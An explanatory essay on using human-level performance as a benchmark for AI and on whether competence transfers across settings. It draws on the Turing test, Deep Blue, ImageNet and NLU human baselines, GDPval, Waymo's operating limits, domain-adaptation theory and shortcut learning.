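# Human-Level Performance as a Benchmark for AI, and Whether Competence Transfers Across Environments

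## What human-level performance and transfer mean

Human-level performance is a score equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated task under stated conditions. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, claims that its cars have had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the miles they have driven with nobody at the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). But in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred those cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

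A self-driving car can have a lower crash rate than human drivers and still fail at something most of them manage, such as staying out of a closed construction zone, because a crash rate is an average over every mile. Whether a good score in one setting predicts good performance in another is a question about transfer, the effect of learning in one environment on performance in another. People began measuring machines against humans before any machine could compete, starting with conversation.

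### How people became the yardstick

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a hidden man and woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. The man's success rate serves as what researchers now call a human baseline, meaning people's measured score on a test, which they compare with a machine's score.

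Turing forecast a weaker performance than the imitation game required. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. (Guessing gives 50 per cent.) The 70 per cent figure was only a prediction about the end of the century, though later writers often treat it as a pass mark.

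Turing chose typed answers for his imitation game because he wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. Failing a machine for its looks seemed to him as pointless as failing a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The first human benchmark therefore excluded driving and every other task that requires a body. It also rewarded machines for imitating human weaknesses. In one of Turing's sample answers, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to do an addition and gets it wrong by 100. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow, inaccurate arithmetic. Turing considered the objection that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a man's and lose the game for that reason. He called it very strong and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine passed anyway, so failing the game proves rather little about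 whether a machine can think.

Five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men. They would work from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal gave the field its name, and one of its aims was to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". It set no human baseline, so the standard is the list of things only people could do in 1955, which gets shorter each time a machine succeeds.

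Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellect. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pairs that passage with a 1976 claim by the statistician I. J. Good, who thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of ultra-intelligent machines. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might well say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this seemed far-fetched to him even at the time.

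In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes it as a specialized chess computer. John McCarthy, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, had shared the hope that chess would serve AI as the fruit fly served genetics, as a subject for experiments with results of general interest. He concluded that the results had often been disappointing and that computer chess had become more of a sport than a vehicle for science.

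One game was too narrow a test. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test", in a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes. A program passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. Lecture slides by Nilsson list sample jobs, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. Some of these require physical work, which Turing's game left out. Machines need only be able to do a job, whether or not anyone uses them for it, because Nilsson expected many present jobs to disappear, as buggy-whip making did.

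MIRI leaned towards Nilsson's test and suggested a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It conceded that probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams. "Human-level" in this sense means the combined ability of a workforce rather than the ability of any one person.

What Nilsson wanted to detect is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A common short definition is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Some researchers prefer a scale to a threshold and grade systems by depth (how well they perform) and breadth (how many kinds of task they perform). MIRI's definition was "efficient cross-domain optimization", which does not mention people, and MIRI treated the ability to carry learning from one domain into another as a sign of generality.

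MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" that a team builds by combining the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most others. With more hardware, many of its scores would rise together, so its abilities would correlate, as human abilities do on intelligence tests. MIRI still did not consider it generally intelligent, because what it learned in one domain would not necessarily help in another. If that is right, neither a long list of good scores nor a correlation among them is evidence of transfer.

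### What people find hard

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in 1988 that it is fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals evolved to see and move well over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people do it slowly and badly. The effort a person feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a task needs. People find chess hard and spotting a traffic cone at dusk effortless because the brain has much more equipment for seeing than for chess.

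In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) collects later cases of the same kind: robots that walk convincingly but collapse when they must also turn a doorknob, and programs that solved college-level mathematics problems but could not add seven ones. These cases date from the 2010s, and leading models can now do the sum, so the paradox is better read as a warning about human intuition than as a fixed list of what machines cannot do.

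Driving requires perception and movement, which are supposed to be hard for machines, yet cars now drive themselves. MIRI remarked in 2013 that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken Google's driverless car as a sign that AGI had arrived. Google built it partly by using what MIRI called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road, freeway on-ramp and parking lot in the country with high precision beforehand. A person who drives well in an unfamiliar town shows that their skill transfers to new places, which a car using a map of the town does not show.

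The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as intelligent once a machine can do it. *Happy Deep Blue Day* (Davies, 2006) repeats the researchers' joke that AI stands for "Almost Implemented". *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (Drew McDermott, 1997) describes how people rushed to assure everyone after Kasparov's defeat that the machine was not really intelligent. McDermott also admitted that a year earlier he had told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best players.

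The people who downgraded chess as a measure of intelligence after 1997 were right about chess, though some of their motive was surely wounded pride and a wish to move the goalposts, and they would have been more convincing had they said so before the match. Newell and his co-authors had warned in 1958 that there might be a way to play chess as different from the human method as the wheel is from the leg. There was, and it did not lead to anything like general intelligence. People who play at grandmaster level have a great deal of other ability, and the mistake was to assume that chess itself required it.

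### Performance and competence

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. In Firestone's examples, a native English speaker who says "swimmed" knows the past tense and has slipped, while someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the knowledge altogether. For a machine, performance is what the system does on a given occasion or test. Competence is the underlying ability that testers have to infer from that performance, and that would also work in other settings.

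Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thinks people make this inference badly. He set out the complaint in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), and two years later he made it one of his "seven deadly sins" of predicting the future of AI. Everyone uses cues about how a person performs one task to estimate how the same person would do at a different one, runs the passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes. Then people hear that a robot or a program has performed some task, and they generalize to a competence in the same way. Brooks says the resulting estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". His example in 2017 was a program that labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could say that much could also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone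 can eat one, and the labelling program could say neither. (Current chatbots can, so the example has aged.)

A driving test relies on this inference. The examiner watches a learner on a few streets, perhaps for half an hour, and the licence then covers freeways, snow and roadworks that the examiner never saw the learner attempt. This is reasonable for people because learners have the same kind of eyes and much the same reflexes as earlier candidates, and they too grew up around moving objects and learned to read other people's intentions. A machine that drives the same half hour perfectly may have none of that behind it. Davis argues in a chapter for the OECD that exams in general can mislead when a machine takes them, because they were designed to distinguish between people or to judge a human candidate's fitness.

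Brooks's argument shows only that a single performance by a machine doesn't justify inferring a general competence. The machine may still have that competence, and researchers have to test each system to find out.

Firestone accepts that a system can perform well without being competent, but adds that it can also be competent and perform badly. Babies drop their toys, but when psychologists show them an object that floats without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. The dropping therefore probably reflects poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity. Machines can also seem incompetent for superficial reasons. Image-recognition networks of the 2010s confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which no person would do unprompted, but the networks had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a co-author gave people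 the same kind of restricted choice, their answers agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict, so part of the strange behaviour came from the restriction.

Firestone accepts at least one failure as a real gap between people and networks of the design tested. In an experiment he reviews, nine networks learned to judge whether two shapes were touching but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The images were simple and people and networks had the same two possible answers, so Firestone could find no superficial explanation for the gap.

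In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner describes a related bias among critics, who judge nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. He calls this "anthropofabulation". A critic with this bias would compare a driverless car with an alert, sober, patient driver and forget the drivers who cause crashes.

Brooks warns against inferring too much from an AI system's success, and Firestone warns against inferring too much from its failure. Researchers can correct both mistakes in much the same way, by testing the system again in a different setting while keeping the task fair.

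### Words for a change of setting

An environment is a setting with its own inputs, rules and conditions. A freeway and a city street are different environments for a car, even where they connect. In *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, a Waymo engineering director told Ethan Baron that collisions are more severe on freeways because speeds are higher, and that construction and police activity can take different forms there.

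Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it encounters in use. A self-driving car trained mostly on city streets would encounter it on its first freeway. Ordinary freeway driving might look easy, but the rare events would be new to the car. Baron quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different".

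Transfer can be positive, zero or negative. Someone who learned to drive in London and rents a car in Paris keeps the skill of braking smoothly, which is positive transfer. Knowing the back streets of Camden makes no difference, which is zero transfer. The habit of keeping left is negative transfer, and it is dangerous because traffic in Paris keeps right.

Engineers can also limit where a system operates instead of relying on transfer. The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the set of roads, areas, speeds and weather in which its makers designed it to drive. Waymo's cars are Level 4 vehicles, which need no human driver within that domain. A car designed for the mapped streets of one city in dry weather has a narrow domain. Regulators add their own limits. Until 21 November 2025, Waymo's California permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in Southern California,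 mainly the city of Los Angeles. The state then extended it to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). The larger permitted area does not show whether the cars' competence had grown to match.

An ordinary driving licence has almost no list of permitted roads and weather attached, because the state trusts people to transfer their skill to new conditions. Brooks argues that a machine does need such limits, because unless its makers carefully restrict its use, a long tail of special cases will take decades to find and fix. A claim that a Level 4 car drives better than people therefore applies, at most, to the roads and weather within its limits.

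## Test scores compared with human baselines

Each choice researchers make when building a human baseline can raise or lower the score a machine must reach.

Researchers setting a human baseline first choose whom to test. The word "superhuman" doesn't settle the choice. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses it in its glossary for performance above "the average or even the best" human performance. Deep Blue had to beat the world chess champion, while language programs of the late 2010s usually had to beat online workers who answered questions for a few dollars an hour.

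Researchers then decide how many people to test and what training, time and tools to give them. *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, used the majority vote of three graduate students as its human baseline. Their vote matched the official answer exactly on 60.7 to 78.6 per cent of items, depending on the type of question. Three other students might have scored quite differently, and a single pooled figure doesn't show by how much.

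METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, put far more work into the baselines in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Professionals with about five years' relevant experience spent 2,529 hours on over 800 attempts. In the two collections with the longer tasks, they succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Even so, 21 of the 169 tasks had no human attempt to draw on, so METR's researchers estimated how long a person would take.

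Finally, researchers have to turn many people's answers into one number. Suppose each person gets 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. The average score is 80 per cent. A majority vote of three people is right when all three are right or exactly two are, so its score is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or about 90 per cent. A vote of five gets 94 per cent. If the researchers give credit whenever at least one of three people was right, the score is 99 per cent. A machine at 92 per cent would be far above people by the average and below them by the vote of five. (Real people share some of their mistakes, so voting helps less than this.)

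### ImageNet's 5.1 per cent

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly competition, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. Under the usual measure, a program had five guesses per picture and was wrong only if none matched the label. The human error rate usually quoted for this task is 5.1 per cent.

A human baseline for ImageNet comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015). The researchers built a web page where a person could scroll through the categories, look at 13 example photographs of each, and pick five. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know that the right category was on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two people who practised beforehand, called A1 and A2, and compared them with GoogLeNet, the network that won the challenge in 2014.

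| Human answers | Practice images | Test images | Human error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| A2 | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Either A1 or A2 right | – | 204 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The 5.1 per cent error rate comes from one person, A1, who had practised on 500 images and worked at about one image a minute. A1 beat GoogLeNet by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.022), while a second person, A2, made twice as many errors as GoogLeNet. Russakovsky and colleagues reported all of this and concluded that a person needs a lot of training to compete.

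The choice of person also changes the year in which machines caught up. The 2013 winner, Clarifai, had an error rate of 11.7 per cent on the full test set, so it had already matched A2. No entry had matched A1 by the end of the 2014 competition, when GoogLeNet's error rate was 6.7 per cent. To match the two people pooled, GoogLeNet would have had to eliminate more than half of its errors. These comparisons are rough because the samples differ, but the gap between A2's 12.0 per cent and the pooled 2.4 per cent is much too wide for that to matter.

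A1 and GoogLeNet also failed on different pictures. About two-thirds of A1's errors came from unfamiliarity with the categories. A1 confused similar animals (the list has more than 120 breeds of dog), overlooked a category, or had seen too few examples. More practice would probably have removed many of these errors. GoogLeNet was good at dog breeds, but roughly a fifth of its errors were on very small or thin objects, such as a pair of sunglasses on a standing person, and A1 made no errors of that kind. Another 13 per cent of GoogLeNet's errors were on photographs with a colour or contrast filter. A driver needs to see thin objects in odd light far more than to recognise dog breeds, so the 1.7-point gap between A1 and GoogLeNet is a nearly useless guide to driving ability.

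Both scores also depend on whether the image labels are correct. Russakovsky and colleagues judged about 5 of the 1,500 labels to be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that close to 20 per cent of the labels are wrong in a separate group of ImageNet pictures, the validation set. In experiments on the same set in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators were given one label at a time and asked whether it fitted the image. For more than 70 per cent of images, they chose some other label at least half as often as the official one. These findings differ partly because Russakovsky and colleagues counted pictures containing several objects as a separate problem from wrong labels.

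Allowing five guesses reduces the difficulty. With one guess, a person who names the desk when the label is "monitor" is marked wrong, whereas a network trained on more than a million labels from the same process can learn which object the labellers tended to prefer. The one-guess score on the validation set nevertheless remains the most widely reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). The paper introduces another relabelled version of the set, which gives a picture several correct labels where needed.

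### Who judges a translation

A translation has no single correct answer, so people have to score it. In 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores that bilingual raters, working sentence by sentence, gave to the machine and human translations. This definition is lenient because a study with few raters is often too small to detect a real difference.

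Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk replied in the same year. They asked professional translators to compare machine and human translations of the same news articles, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as whole documents. The translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they saw whole documents. This makes sense, because someone who sees only one sentence cannot notice that the translation calls the same company by two different names. The systems in this dispute are long obsolete, but the dispute showed that a parity result can depend on who the judges are and how much of the text they see.

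### Superhuman scores in reading tests

Sennrich also co-authored a wider critique of such claims, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023). It examined tests of natural language understanding in which people had fallen well down the rankings. The human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks in English, and thirtieth on SQuAD2.0, which asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

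"What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?" reports that people and machines were mostly not scored on the same set of SuperGLUE questions. Machines answered every question, but on most tasks the human baseline came from a sample of 100. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, that was 3 per cent of the test. Crowd workers, whose answers were combined by majority vote, scored 89.0 per cent, and the best of the leading machines scored 92.4. A sample of 100 questions leaves an uncertainty of roughly six points either way, so the human score on the full test could easily have been higher than the machine's.

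Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and was unpublished for some tasks. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the low human scores, which is plausible, but they did not test this by paying people more. Scoring also varied. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human figure is an average of individual scores, while most of the other tasks used a majority vote. In the first version of SQuAD, the researchers took one worker's answer as the human prediction and marked it against the other workers' answers. A worker who highlighted a slightly longer phrase than the rest lost marks, and the best systems scored 8.3 points higher than people.

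Some of the official answers were wrong. One question asks what changes the motion of a moving object. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Nobody could get both right by reading the passage, but a program might do so by picking up an accidental pattern in the data. Tedeschi and colleagues give several examples of programs that did well this way. Some models could often predict whether a sentence followed from another without being given the other one, because the workers who wrote the false sentences had often used words such as "not". In another study, a model called BART answered 76 per cent of questions correctly when the questions and answers had already appeared in its training data, but less than 2 per cent when neither had.

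This last result bears directly on transfer. The 76 per cent did measure performance, but only on familiar questions, and it mostly reflected memory. A human baseline beside it would have made it look like competence at answering questions in general. Only changing the questions could reveal the role of memory, however good the human baseline was.

Tedeschi and colleagues say there was no real evidence that language models had superhuman abilities, but also that nobody could claim people were still better without a properly designed comparison. The systems they studied are now several generations old, so their paper doesn't show what current models can do. ChatGPT, which was new at the time, did worse than the specialised programs on these tests. Their criticisms of method are less dated. They recommended training and paying people properly, which they compared with the effort that goes into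 improving systems. They also asked researchers to publish each person's answers, so that anyone could work out the best, worst and average human scores.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, used measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to develop a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They turned it into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure the difference between people and models reliably. If that is right, readers cannot check a typical "superhuman" claim, though it may still be true.

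*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers who use a human baseline state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison.

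*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, omits a human baseline on the grounds that a human pass rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading, none of which has a standard setting. That is true, but it seems a better reason to state the settings than to leave out the baseline. The paper bases its pass mark on what the work requires and cites reference solutions as evidence that the mark is attainable. These solutions show that somebody can meet the standard, but not how often a working analyst does.

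### Models against professionals

OpenAI's GDPval is the nearest thing to Nilsson's employment test. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on real work by a professional. The tasks cover only work that people do at a computer, whereas Nilsson's list included a housekeeping cleaner. The professionals had at least four years' experience, with an average of fourteen, and they passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. They are a more demanding baseline than three students or a worker paid $3.60 an hour.

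For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's file with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts rated the file from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

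That figure is close to 50 per cent, but it counts ties in the model's favour, which puts parity above 50 per cent. If the model and the professional were equally good and graders called a share *t* of comparisons a tie, the model would win (1 − *t*)/2 of all comparisons and win or tie (1 + *t*)/2. With 10 per cent ties, parity would be 55 per cent.

Models have since scored well above any such threshold. In April 2026, Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* reported GDPval scores of 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If these figures again count wins and ties together, GPT-5.5 would only be equal to the professionals if about 70 per cent of its comparisons were ties, which is hard to believe. On GDPval's tasks, and by its grading method, the best models produce better files than experienced professionals.

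It is unclear how well these scores reflect the ability to do the professionals' jobs. The human graders agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time. Many researchers now replace them with a model, which is cheaper. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval tasks to study AI's energy use, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. The model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72 per cent, which is close to the rate among human graders, but with so few comparisons the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 84 per cent.

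The tasks are also fully explained. Patwardhan and colleagues tried an earlier version of the test with prompts cut to 42 per cent of their length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the missing context, though newer models may cope better. Professionals would presumably do worse with a vague brief too, but they can usually ask for clarification. Finding out what a client wants is a large part of most office jobs, and the main GDPval score does not measure it.

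A win rate also counts every loss the same. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 3 per cent of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Whether that is worse than ordinary practice depends on how often professionals make such mistakes. Because these mistakes are rare, measuring their frequency takes a much larger human baseline than measuring average performance, and the problem is more severe for driving.

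Harder tests lower AI scores again but don't establish how well people would do. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, think it is a mistake to choose occupations by their share of the economy, as OpenAI did. Their test, *GDPx*, covers the fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and cybersecurity. When it was released in November 2026, the best model scored 12 per cent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month. Without people's results on the same tasks, under stated conditions, we can't tell whether 12 per cent is far below a good professional's score or well above it.

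### People working with AI

Most professionals who use a model will check its work, and the GDPval researchers estimated what that does to the time saved. A professional asks the model for a file, reviews it, and does the task alone if the file is not good enough. The expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review its file, *w* the share of tasks on which the model wins, and *H* the time a professional needs unaided. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a professional if nobody checked its work. With a win rate of 39 per cent and one round of checking, the gain fell to 1.12 times. GPT-4o won only 12.5 per cent of the time, and using it in this way made people slower.

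Since the model's own time is only a few minutes, the method saves time when *w* is greater than roughly *R*/*H*, or 27 per cent. The answer therefore depends heavily on *H*, the human baseline, and *H* comes from the professionals' own reports of how long the work took, which reviewers checked but nobody timed. If the true average were 300 minutes instead of 404, GPT-5's saving would almost disappear. (A model that wins much more often, as recent ones do, has far more room for error.)

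This is a calculation about a person and a model working as a team, and nobody observed such a team at work. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study these teams directly. They object that the field treats a problem as solved once a machine working alone beats a person working alone, and they argue that developers who aim at this target will build substitutes for people. They would rather measure how much more a person can achieve with an AI than without it. Tests of a machine on its own give no credit for asking a useful question, admitting doubt, or helping the user learn. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible can make the team of person and AI perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the more complex system will be wrong.

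One objection is that recruiting people is slow and expensive, while a developer can run a fixed set of questions overnight. Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing: cheap tests of the machine alone, then trials with simulated users, and finally trials with real people for systems close to release. They concede that simulated users probably show less bias, tiredness and variety than real people. Another objection is that people differ so much that results would be hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues answer with the standard methods of human research, such as larger samples and testing the same person under several conditions. These answers are reasonable, but Tedeschi and Wei found researchers neglecting such methods even in the much simpler task of testing people alone.

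The case for testing people and AI as teams is stronger than the case that current tests shape what developers build. Experiments have found that a person and an AI together can do better or worse than either alone, which testing the AI by itself would not reveal. The claim that a different kind of test would lead developers to build different products rests mostly on economic theory about incentives. Firms also have a financial reason to replace labour, whatever researchers measure.

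Human baselines would still be needed after the change. The first study that Kulveit and colleagues propose would compare four ways of solving real problems from open-source software projects: a developer alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Without results for developers working alone, nobody could tell whether the AI had helped. The study would also test developers without assistance before and after they worked with the AI, to find out whether their own skill had improved, which requires a baseline for each person.

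Kulveit and colleagues take self-driving cars as their example of a machine that "absolutely needs robust, standalone evaluation". They add that such a car still belongs to a larger system, in which other people share the road, operators watch over fleets, and drivers take over when the car reaches its limits. Drivers do take over from driver-assistance systems, but not from a Level 4 vehicle. A passenger in the back seat cannot correct its mistakes as an accountant can correct a spreadsheet. Deciding whether to put such a car on the road in place of a human driver requires a comparison with human drivers. Nobody can set millions of motorists the same test, so the baseline has to come from their crash records.

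## What learning theory says about transfer

Crash records and test scores both describe cases that are already over, but people mostly want them as forecasts. Mathematicians can state fairly exactly when such a forecast is sound. Suppose a model, meaning a trained program, answers *m* test questions that played no part in its training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far its error rate on the test is likely to be from its long-run error rate. The chance that they differ by *ε* or more is at most

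2*e*<sup>−2*m*ε²</sup>

With 10,000 questions and a difference of two percentage points, that is 2*e*<sup>−8</sup>, or about 1 in 1,500.

This works only if the test questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the later cases, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up at the same rates. A random poll of 10,000 Ohio voters gives an accurate picture of Ohio but no guarantee about France, and polling a million Ohioans would not change that. Similarly, driving another million miles in Phoenix would give a more precise estimate of how well a car drives in Phoenix. The car may drive just as well in Boston, but any argument that it will must rely on some connection between the two cities.

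### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a guarantee based on such a connection. They considered models that answer yes-or-no questions. Developers train the model in a source domain, where they have plenty of labelled examples, and use it in a target domain, where they have few or none. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then has to work for a new one. The result is

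target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + *λ*

Here *λ* is the joint error. To find it, take the single model that does best on the two domains together, and add its error in the source to its error in the target. The divergence, *d*, measures how different the domains are for the kind of model in use. Take any two models that the training method could have produced and compare how often they disagree with each other in the source and in the target. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair shows, so it runs from 0 to 2. (Estimating it from a sample adds another term, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

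With a source error of 5 per cent, a divergence of 0.4 and a joint error of 2 per cent, the bound on target error is 5 + 20 + 2 = 27 per cent. The proof compares the trained model, A, with the best joint model, B, which is assumed here to err in 1 per cent of cases in each domain. In the source, A and B can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 6 per cent of cases. Moving to the target can raise their rate of disagreement by at most half the divergence, or 20 points, to 26 per cent. In the target, A can be wrong only where B is wrong or where the two disagree, which is at most 1 + 26 = 27 per cent of cases.

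A's error in the target could be anything from zero to 27 per cent, because the bound assumes the worst case at every step. The 20 points come from the pair of models whose rate of disagreement changes most between the domains, and A and B need not be that pair. If they disagree no more often in the target than in the source, A's error there is at most 7 per cent. The bound therefore does not predict that A will fail in a quarter of cases. It is informative when it is low, because a small source error, divergence and joint error together guarantee good performance in the target.

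That guarantee is hard to get in practice. Researchers can estimate the divergence without correct answers from the target domain by training a second model to tell which domain a case came from. If it does little better than guessing, the domains are close, at least for models of that kind. Estimating the joint error, however, requires correct answers from the target, and Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough of those answers would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere.

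They assumed that the joint error was negligible in their own experiments, which used Amazon reviews of five kinds of product. This is reasonable because "excellent" is praise for both a toaster and a novel. The assumption is less reasonable for driving, because traffic laws vary from place to place. Most American cities let drivers turn right on a red light after stopping, but New York City generally forbids it. A camera image of a junction could look the same in either place, so the divergence could be tiny, but no single rule based on the image would be right in both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that bringing two domains closer together may not be enough when no model has a low error on both.

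An engineer would solve this by telling the car which city it is in. That removes the joint error, but it also allows two models to behave identically in one city and oppositely in the other, so the divergence reaches its maximum and the bound rises to at least 100 per cent. The engineer would still be right to do it, and the bound is too pessimistic to be useful here.

The estimated distance between domains was more useful for ranking them than for predicting error. When Ben-David and colleagues trained models on reviews of other products and tested them on reviews of clothing, the more distant products gave higher errors. But the estimated distance for books and DVDs was so large that the bound exceeded 50 per cent, the error rate from guessing, and they warn that their plotted bounds are not "numerical proxies for the true error". They also calculated when source data stops being worth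 using. With settings close to those of the reviews, this happened at about 3,130 labelled examples from the target domain. Beyond that, under their formula, it is better to ignore the source data, even an infinite amount of it. A company's huge mileage in one city may therefore be less useful in another than a modest amount of local driving, though the 3,130 figure applies to simple word-counting models, not to cars.

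### Shortcuts

Two systems with the same test score can make very different errors in a new setting because they learned different rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's demonstration, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When location no longer indicated which shape was present, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use location instead of shape.

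At least three rules fit the original pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No number of ordinary test pictures could have distinguished these rules.

The demonstration also shows that we can learn little about a particular model from a bound. Suppose the shape rule and the location rule are the only candidates. They never disagree on the original pictures but disagree on half of the pictures when the shapes are placed at random, so the divergence is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The shape rule is always right, so the joint error is zero. The bound is therefore 0 + 50 + 0 = 50 per cent for both rules, even though the location rule errs half the time and the shape rule never does.

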